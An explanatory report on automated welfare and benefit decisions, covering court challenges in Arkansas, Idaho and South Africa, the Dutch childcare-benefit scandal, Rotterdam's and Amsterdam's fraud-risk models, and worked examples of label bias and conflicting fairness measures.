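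The courts stopped the formula on a different ground, inadequate public notice. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. State law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment, but the department had announced changes to the programme without revealing that a formula would replace the nurse's discretion. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted it. Neither ruling required the formula to be accurate or the department to explain it to each person, so the state could in principle have published the same formula and started again.

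A federal court in Idaho went further. The state set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities using a statistical formula fitted to past spending, which makes the formula a learned rule in the full sense. When budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015, an appeals court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* upheld an order barring the state from cutting budgets based on notices that did not give adequate reasons. The trial judge then examined the formula itself. Its makers had discarded about two-thirds of their records as incomplete or implausible and fitted the formula to the rest. In March 2016, the judge held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He required the state to repair it, test it regularly, and ensure that people who could not contest a budget alone had a suitable representative.

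*Ledgerwood* gives the public a chance to object before a formula takes effect, which helps only if someone can understand what the agency publishes. *K.W. v. Armstrong* treats poor training data as a violation of the rights of the person whose budget depends on that data. An agency that wanted a learned rule to satisfy both would publish the formula, the number of records used to fit it, the number discarded and the size of its errors on cases it was not fitted to.

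### South Africa: an appeal that repeated the check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough money to support themselves. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some 8 million people. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency checked each application against government records of tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. Each month it also asked banks how much money had gone into the applicant's account. If the total exceeded R624, the agency refused the grant for that month. When the bank's figure conflicted with the government records, the agency used the bank's figure.

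The bank check added up deposits regardless of their purpose. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023), the agency counted child maintenance, money held for relatives and gifts from friends to someone who had run out of food. A woman with no income who was keeping R700 for her sister, for example, would lose the grant. The institute, a think tank, brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, so the synopsis is one side's account, but the institute filed statements from 79 affected people with the case.

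The government's records were also out of date. A 2021 study by a South African research unit and the country's Treasury found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. It estimated that the checks wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, an exclusion error of roughly 35%.

Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal to a tribunal, again online. The regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not provided with the application, but the application form had no place for extra documents, so the woman in the example could not send a letter from her sister at either stage. According to the synopsis, between 0.5% and 0.83% of appeals succeeded from July to October 2022. Every appeal against a finding that the applicant had too much money failed, and there were 1.2 to 1.5 million of those appeals every month.

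An appeal decided on the same data as the original decision will usually reach the same result, right or wrong, so such figures don't prove that the original decisions were nearly always right. Suppose a third of the people appealing were eligible. Even at the highest success rate, and if every success went to an eligible person, the tribunal would have corrected only about 2.5% of the wrongful refusals it saw.

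In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa, Gauteng Division, Pretoria, found the system unconstitutional in most of the respects that the applicants had challenged (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). He held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and he struck down both the bank check and the database checks. He also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices. The regulation on appeals had said that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence, and he deleted the word "not" so that it permits new evidence.

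The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. It argued that a wider appeal would solve the other problems, since anyone the checks wrongly excluded could then get the error corrected. Twala disagreed. He thought the wait between application and appeal would be far too long for applicants who may not know where their next meal is coming from. He also called it absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's own databases.

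Twala also found that the state had designed the barriers to keep numbers down and save money. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the checks cannot account for the whole drop.

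The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, for the applicants in the case, said there are now one million appeals a month and 99% are refused. Herman van Eeden, for the social development department, answered that staff could never process 15 million people a month by hand. He said that unsuccessful grant applicants learn why they were refused and can then update the relevant database. A research centre, as a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support needs intelligible reasons specific to the person. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the Treasury warned in its grounds of appeal that the bank and database checks would end if it lost, leaving a high risk of fraud.

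Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November, when officials told Parliament they could not complete a permanent replacement for the grant without the judgment.

### What two studies of court cases add

Other American benefit programmes have had similar trouble. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets in which people challenged algorithmic decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. She traces wrong outcomes to failures in translating legal requirements into computation, which can result from flawed data, poor design choices or a system's inherent limits. South Africa's stale records are an example of flawed data, and Michigan's use of silence as evidence of fraud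 is an example of poor design. Dockets cover only disputes that reached court, so the study can identify causes of failure but not how often benefit systems fail.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, asks what people need to win disputes over algorithmic decisions. He collected 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, credit, housing and government benefits, and recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained. They had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they had the outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. A win was a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

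| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open | Win rate among closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six losses with full access were cases against online platforms, which an American statute shields from liability.

The gap between 9% and the other rates is large but doesn't show that access causes success, as Stewart himself stresses. Strong cases attract better lawyers, who obtain more evidence. Stewart also counted borderline challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such challengers are more likely to win anyway. He coded every case himself. The open cases matter less. Even if every open case without access ended in a win and every open case with access ended in a loss, challengers with access would still have the higher success rate,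 at 72% compared with 64%.

The paper is more useful where it distinguishes explaining a decision from giving people the means to contest it. Someone who learns that a risk score was 0.73 understands the decision but can't tell whether the score is right. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the decision with different inputs and see whether the outcome changes, which a person could do without access to the model's internals. In Arkansas, Dobbs's lawyer could have changed one answer at a time to find the one that moved Dobbs into a group with fewer hours. In South Africa, removing the sister's R700 would have changed a refusal to an approval. Such a test shows which fact mattered, but the person still has to argue that the fact was wrong or that the law does not allow the agency to count it.

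### Whether appeals are enough

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if notice reaches the person, the person appeals and the reviewer recognises the error. The share of errors that appeals correct is the product of these three rates. If notices reach 90% of the people wrongly refused, a quarter of those people appeal and reviewers get 80% of the appeals right, the process corrects 18% of the errors. Even if reviewers got every appeal right, more than three-quarters of the errors would remain.

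Some people in Michigan never got past the notice stage, and almost no one in Australia reached external review. In South Africa, people appealed by the million, but the tribunal could not consider the evidence that would have made a difference, so more appeals alone would not solve the problem.

Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions. Neither figure is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and many with good cases never appeal. An agency that relies on complaints to judge its rule will underestimate the harm to those least able to complain.

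Gilman objects, as Carney did about Robodebt, that individual hearings cannot repair a fault that affects everyone. Hearings are still needed because nobody at an agency can foresee every reason why money might pass through a poor person's bank account, and the agency learns of the others through appeals. But reviewers also need a way to refer repeated errors back to the agency, as Australia's new tribunal can, and the agency must then also correct the decisions that nobody appealed.

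Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human raised their trust in a benefits AI only slightly in surveys by Mengchen Dong and colleagues. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes the surveys, which covered more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human administrator with a longer wait, for example eight weeks, and a faster AI that was 5 to 30% more likely to reject a claim wrongly. Benefit recipients objected to the AI more than other people did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

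The appeal in the experiment was hypothetical, and people who had won a real one might feel differently. An appeal can also correct mistakes whether or not it reassures anyone, and building trust is not its main purpose. The surveys do weaken a common argument for launching with a known error rate, which is that people will accept faster decisions as long as they can challenge them. The people whom the errors would affect were the least willing to accept faster decisions on those terms.

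### What must work before launch

To give usable notice, an agency should send the decision by at least two routes, including one that doesn't require an online account, and should never treat silence as an admission. It can test the routes during a shadow run by sending a harmless message to a sample of people, including former claimants, and counting how many reply. Such a test would have revealed Michigan's dormant accounts within a couple of weeks.

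The notice should identify the fact that decided the case, where the agency got it, the rule it applied and what would have led to a different result. "Your income is too high" does not help someone who doesn't know which deposit the bank reported. For a formula like the one in Arkansas, the person needs to see which answers changed since the last assessment and how many hours each change removed. Staff who cannot explain a sample of cases this way before launch will not be able to do so at a hearing.

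**Payment pending appeal.** If this rule had applied in Michigan, Bauserman would have kept his tax refund. The Michigan Star's *Audit* reports that a state judge has since barred the agency from collecting alleged overpayments while claimants appeal. The rule costs little when the agency is trying to recover past payments, but more when it would have to keep paying. If a million South African appellants each received R370 for one extra month, it would cost R370 million, and some of that would go to ineligible people. A government can limit the cost by deciding appeals quickly. First-time applicants have no payment to continue, so quick decisions and back pay matter most for them.

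The reviewer must be able to accept new evidence, question the data and overrule the program. Staff can test this with mock appeals, using cases they already know the program got wrong. If the reviewers uphold the program in most of them, the appeal does not work. In South Africa, a single mock appeal about money held for a relative would have exposed the defect, because the regulations did not let the reviewer see proof of this.

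## Risk scores trained on past cases: Dutch childcare benefits and Rotterdam

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied rules that people had written, whereas the Dutch tax authority and the city of Rotterdam used models trained on old case files to select suspicious-looking claimants for checks. Officials then judged each selected case. Both governments have since dropped their models.

### The childcare benefits model

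Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can have the state pay part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family may have to pay something back even if it has made no mistake. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee, describes the risk classification model that the tax authority introduced in 2013:

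1. The authority compared past applications that it had classed as correct with others that it had classed as incorrect, and built a model with several dozen risk factors.
2. Each new application received points for every factor that applied to it, and the total was its risk score.
3. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically.
4. It suspended payments to the highest-scoring applicants and passed their files to an official for a manual check.

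The official saw the score but no reason for it. A high score could have come from something odd in the application, or only from the parent's resemblance to people whose past applications had been wrong. Without knowing which, the official would struggle to correct the model and might assume from the start that something was wrong.

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the answer changed the score. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which foreigners can have, so an agency that doubted a parent's residence could have checked the residence record.

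An auditor could have found this fault by reading the list of inputs, without any data or statistics. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority did not assess the model's risks to human rights before using it.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

The authority's decisions after the manual check did the most to ruin families. It took back all the benefits it had paid if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parents had paid their own share late or not in full.

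Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €12,500 a year. It receives 96% of that, or €12,000, and must pay the other €500 itself, but the parents pay only €300. Reducing the benefit in proportion would cost them about €200, but the authority could demand the whole €12,000. A high-earning family with the same bill and the same shortfall would have received a third of the cost and would owe about €4,200, so the poorer family could owe nearly three times as much for the same mistake.

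Officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. If such a parent had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. That barred the parent from paying in instalments. Both families in the example would have been over the limit. Officials had adopted the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

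Some families lost their homes. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had wrongly accused, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

### The model, the law and the officials

The model helped the tax authority choose which parents to check, but the repayment rules determined how much those parents had to repay. A parent with a missing signature would have owed €12,000 even if the authority had picked files at random. Under a proportionate law, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged would have lost payments for a while and had to prove a valid claim, which is serious but rarely ruinous.

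A parliamentary committee that examined fraud policy as a whole concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered unprecedented injustice. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), which the government set up after the scandal, summarises the second inquiry's findings on the law. When ministers tightened the rules in 2013, the Council of State advised them to reserve the word "fraud" for intentional deceit. They rejected the advice and counted any culpable failure to provide information as fraud, so someone who made an honest mistake could be treated as a fraudster. The Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, itself upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the childcare rules until October 2019.

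Officials did harm that required no model. The data protection authority found that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led staff to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to keep demanding money from people whether or not the accusations against them were sound. When parents asked what was missing from their files, the tax authority often did not answer.

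The cabinet admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that parents of foreign origin had also been more likely to face investigation, across several methods of selection. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory use of personal data in its checks. Nobody has established how many of the victims were selected by the model and how many were picked by hand by officials.

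The law probably made the model worse as well. If an unsigned contract was enough to label an application "incorrect", careless parents and organised fraudsters got the same label, and the program could only learn to flag both groups together. Before launch, testers should therefore have followed some applications with trivial faults through to the final bill, which would have revealed the €12,000 demand before any family received one.

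### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version in use in 2020 and 2021 and examined how it worked.

The training data came from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included unintentional breaches of the rules. The model had 315 inputs, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and produced a number, and each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the trees before it. The model added these numbers and rescaled the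 total to give a risk score between 0 and 1.

Rotterdam ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Some of the input data were poor. One variable recorded a person's language as a number, and the city admitted it did not know what the code 0 meant. Many people had that code, and they were over-represented among the high scores. Age affected the score more than any other variable, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880. The model gave young people high scores based on those few cases.

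### What the audit did and found

Lighthouse Reports spent two years on freedom of information requests and negotiations. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it, without names, in the source code of some charts. It never released the labels.

Because the reporters had the model, they could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference between the scores had to come from gender, because the copies were otherwise identical. The reporters counted a person as flagged if the score fell within the range of the highest tenth of scores in the original data.

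The comparison matters because raw differences can mislead. Parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the flagged group. But when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the flagged share rose to only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the gap came from other characteristics that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships.

The reporters then changed several facts at once to build archetypes, which are invented profiles based on recipients they had met.

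| Profile | Compared with | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Woman | Man | 1.25 |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Rotterdam's model had no field for ethnicity, but language was a usable proxy for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Deleting "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" from the childcare model might similarly have left other variables that served as proxies for citizenship.

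The audit shows how the model treated people, but not whether those with higher scores broke the rules more often. If they did, a working model should flag more of them. The reporters would have needed the labels to find out, preferably for randomly selected cases. Some of the altered copies described improbable people, such as pensioners with toddlers, but the results were mostly similar on a synthetic data set that the reporters generated as a check.

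Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said that its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the variables four times before abandoning the model in 2021. The code included a distributional check, a script that compared the flagged group with everyone else by gender, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. Amsterdam later tried to build a model without these faults and tested it on live applications.

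### Label bias and the feedback loop

Label bias means that the recorded outcome differs from the truth in a way that depends on who the person is. It can occur without any prejudice in the program, or even in the officials. Suppose an agency serves two districts, East and West, with 10,000 claimants each, and 10% of the claims in each district contain an error.

1. In the first year the agency makes 600 checks in East and 400 in West, perhaps because its office is in East. Within each district it picks people by lot.
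2. It finds errors in 10% of the checks, so it records 60 in East and 40 in West.
3. It trains a model on all 20,000 claimants and counts everyone it has not checked as correct. Errors now appear in 0.6% of East's claims and 0.4% of West's, and the model ranks East higher.
4. In the second year it checks the 1,000 claimants with the highest scores. All of them live in East.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
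| Claims that are wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks in year 1 | 600 | 400 |
| Errors found in year 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Checks in year 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Errors found in year 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Errors on record after two years | 160 | 40 |

East looked 1.5 times as risky after one year and looks four times as risky after two. If the agency retrains the model on the new records, it will send its investigators back to East. The model has not made the checks more effective, because investigators still find an error in one check out of ten. The 1,000 wrong claims in West will go undiscovered, and the agency has investigated 900 people in East whose claims were correct.

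Training only on people whom the agency has investigated fixes this version of the problem. Both districts then show an error rate of 10%, so the model does not learn to rate either as riskier. Rotterdam did train on investigated cases, but the way an agency picks those cases can still bias the model. Suppose the checks in East follow tip-offs and find errors 30% of the time, while the checks in West are random and find errors 10% of the time. The model will learn that living in East triples the risk, although the difference comes from the tip-offs.

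Rotterdam's training data mixed sources in this way, combining random picks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of whole categories, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random sample, and the city retrained the model every year. Lighthouse Reports therefore had good grounds to suspect label bias, but without the labels it could not measure the bias or tell whether a feedback loop had developed.

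Investigators can also treat people differently once a check has begun. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis at the UWV, the Dutch employee benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The minister wants an investigation, and part of the gap may have other causes. But if the agency trained a model on those fines, the model would reproduce the gap, and the agency could then cite the model's scores as an objective reason for checking the same people.

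Checking a random sample of cases breaks the feedback loop if the agency keeps those cases separate from the rest and investigates them all in the same way. In the example, a few hundred randomly chosen cases from each district would have shown error rates near 10% in both, and revealed that the model's higher risk scores for East were an artefact. A random sample can't correct for investigators who are harder on some people than on others, so a second investigator should review some of the cases without seeing names.

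### The SyRI judgment

On 5 February 2020, while Rotterdam was running its model, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind a larger system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI let Dutch public bodies pool up to 17 categories of personal data, including tax, debt, housing and education records, and run them through a risk model. The government then received reports naming people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Civil rights groups had sued, and the court found that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

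The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. They had to decide whether the legislation struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on everyone whose data were used. On proportionality, they noted that the law covered so many kinds of data that hardly any personal information fell outside it. No independent body had to decide before each project whether it needed all those data.

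The court gave the most weight to the lack of transparency. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. The state denied that SyRI was a self-learning system, but the court said it could not verify this. It was also impossible to verify that the model did not link fraud to poverty or a migrant background. This was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods.

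The court held that a government which keeps a model secret cannot show that the intrusion is justified. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it left agencies free to use risk scores with better safeguards. The state did not appeal. People cannot easily change their age or first language to lower a score, though the worry that they would game a disclosed model has some force for a factor such as an undeclared bank account.

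### The 2026 call to stop, and the government's reply

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme advised the government to halt its current uses of data-driven profiling, meaning sorting people by shared characteristics drawn from data, for instance to decide whom to check for fraud. It also advised the government to prevent the practice from spreading. It gave several reasons. No single law governs the practice, so each agency largely supervises itself. Different agencies repeatedly suspect the same groups, and an appeal against one decision does not reveal that pattern. Statistical corrections alone do not remove the risk of discrimination. Agencies often justify profiling as more efficient than random checks but frequently cannot prove it, and compensation after a failure can cost billions.

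The commission recommends that agencies check people at random or check everyone. If the government keeps profiling, the commission says it should first have to prove that a system has no direct or indirect discriminatory effect, and then monitor it continuously. The commission repeated its call to end profiling in its final report on 8 June (NL Times, *State commission*, 2026). Two days later, a member of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to carry out the recommendations (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026).

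The government has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. On the day of the final report, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, urged public bodies to sign up for a voluntary test for discrimination risks in their own work, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). He promised to answer the profiling report in a single cabinet response to the commission. In mid-October, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) still discussed the planning of that response.

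At least one agency, DUO, is developing a new fraud detection system in the meantime, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). DUO pays student grants, and had used an algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from home. The algorithm disproportionately selected students with a migrant background, and the government apologised, repaid fines and paid compensation. The article also reports that the education minister has promised an independent check before the new system starts. This plan is closer to the commission's second-best option than to its main advice.

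### The case for risk scores

Random checks also fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In Rotterdam's random sample, 79% had broken no rule. The city's internal evaluation found its model 50% more accurate than random selection, and if that means half as many breaches again for the same number of checks, the comparison looks like this:

| | 1,000 checks by score | 1,000 checks by lot | 1,500 checks by lot |
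|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | 315 | 210 | 315 |
| People investigated who had broken no rule | 685 | 790 | 1,185 |

To find as many breaches by choosing people at random, the city would have had to investigate 500 more people who had done nothing wrong. Even a weak score can therefore spare many people a home visit. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, nevertheless called it "essentially random guessing" and thought it too poor to use. Rotterdam also argued that it is kinder to find a mistake early, before the overpayment has grown. Checking everyone would catch mistakes early too, but with 30,000 recipients it would mean investigating some 23,700 people without cause each year, unless the check were very light. A light check of everyone can also be dangerous, as Robodebt's comparison of income records showed.

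The table doesn't show who the 685 people are. Random checks would give every recipient the same chance of being investigated, about one in 30 a year, while the score makes an investigation much more likely for people such as the migrant mother in the audit. Someone could reasonably prefer 1,185 needless investigations spread evenly to 685 concentrated on people who already have the most trouble with officials, especially if a needless investigation can end in a large debt.

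An agency that wants to defend its score should also investigate a random sample of cases. The investigators must not know which cases came from the score, or they may search those harder and find more. The agency should count how many people it investigated needlessly, in total and in each group. It should also compare how much money each method recovered, since a score that mainly finds forms people forgot to submit can have a high success rate but recover little money. Finally, it should test a simple hand-written rule, such as checking people whose employer has just reported a new job. If that rule finds as much as the score, it is hard to justify using 315 personal details.

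A random sample of 500 cases would be enough to test the score as a whole. With an error rate of 21%, the margin of error would be under four percentage points either way, small enough to detect an advantage as large as the one Rotterdam reported. But a minority that makes up a tenth of recipients would contribute only about 50 of those cases, and its margin would be about 11 points. Unless the agency sampled such groups more heavily, it could show that its score works on average and still know very little about the people it flags most.

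## Fairness tests and live pilots: Amsterdam and Britain

Rotterdam wrote a script to compare how its model treated different groups but never used it. Amsterdam tested a similar model for bias, corrected it, tried it on live applications and abandoned it when the trial went badly. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deployed a model and later released a fairness analysis with important parts blacked out.

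### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application for welfare and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those they investigated. They projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

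The engineers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An applicant who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

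A model that people can read may still be trained on poor records. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy", which it admitted staff had applied subjectively. More than half of the training cases carried this label, although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they dealt with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Because flagged cases were so overrepresented in the training data, the model's scores were likely to be too high for ordinary applicants.

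### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city did a shadow run of the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. The run showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

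The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. This baseline let officials compare the model with the caseworkers' actual decisions rather than with an imaginary unbiased process.

### Measures of group fairness and why they conflict

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of a fair model, and these three are among the most common:

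- **Equal flag rates:** the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal wrongful-flag rates:** among people whose claims are correct, the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision:** among the people flagged, the same share of each group has a claim that really is wrong.

Amsterdam used another measure, the number of wrongful flags in a group divided by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports calculated all four measures for the city's original model.

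| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of correct applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (Amsterdam's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Precision | 60.40% | 66.67% |

The model did worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on precision, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly. The percentages also imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, and that difference makes it impossible to satisfy every measure at once.

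The conflict is easier to see with more extreme numbers. Suppose groups A and B make 1,000 claims each, and 200 of A's claims and 600 of B's are wrong. The table compares a model that is equally accurate in both groups with three versions an agency might try in order to make it fairer.

| Version | Flags in A (right + wrongful) | Flags in B (right + wrongful) | Flag rate, A / B | Wrongful-flag rate, A / B | Precision, A / B |
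|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 120 + 80 | 360 + 40 | 20% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 90% |
| Precision differs | 120 + 80 | 160 + 40 | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 80% |
| Wrongful-flag rate differs | 160 + 40 | 160 + 40 | 20% / 20% | 5% / 10% | 80% / 80% |
| Flag rate differs | 120 + 80 | 60 + 40 | 20% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 60% |

Any two of the measures can be equal, but never all three. To see why, let *q* be the share of a group that the model flags, *v* its precision and *p* the share of claims that are wrong. Wrongful flags make up *q*(1 − *v*) of the group and correct claims make up 1 − *p*, so the wrongful-flag rate is

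*f* = *q*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *p*).

If *q* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, then *f* must differ unless the model makes no wrongful flags.

An agency can have two kinds of equality at once if it accepts a worse result elsewhere. In this example, the version with equal flag rates and equal wrongful-flag rates finds 60% of the wrong claims in group A but only 27% of those in group B. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

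The example also shows a weakness in Amsterdam's measure. In the third row the model wrongly flags 4% of each group, so it would pass the city's test. But a person in B with a correct claim is twice as likely to be flagged as one in A, because B has the same number of wrongful flags but half as many correct claims. The city chose its measure to share out the burden of needless investigations, and it rejected precision as too concerned with efficiency. The wrongful-flag rate matters more to an applicant who has done nothing wrong.

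Amsterdam's measure does have a practical advantage, because an agency can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. To calculate the wrongful-flag rate, the agency must also estimate how many unflagged claims are correct, and it needs to check a random sample of claims to do that soundly.

### Reweighting

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

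Suppose the data contained 100 applicants from each group, and investigators had labelled 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applicants investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, the group counts as 50 investigation-worthy applicants and 50 others. Swapping the two weights does the same for Western applicants. Using, say, the number of addresses as a stand-in for nationality then no longer helps the program predict the labels. The city needed people's nationality to make this correction, even though nationality was not an input to the program.

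By the city's measure, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. But the gap in precision grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew too. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, and its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

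Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that correcting bias against migrants as a whole could still leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination is hard because each subdivision leaves fewer people in each group.

### Reviews, objections and the city council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of Dutch government algorithms, lists assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights. It also claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and could judge applications better than staff. The entry still made these claims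 in September 2025, two years after the pilot, although it marked the algorithm as out of use.

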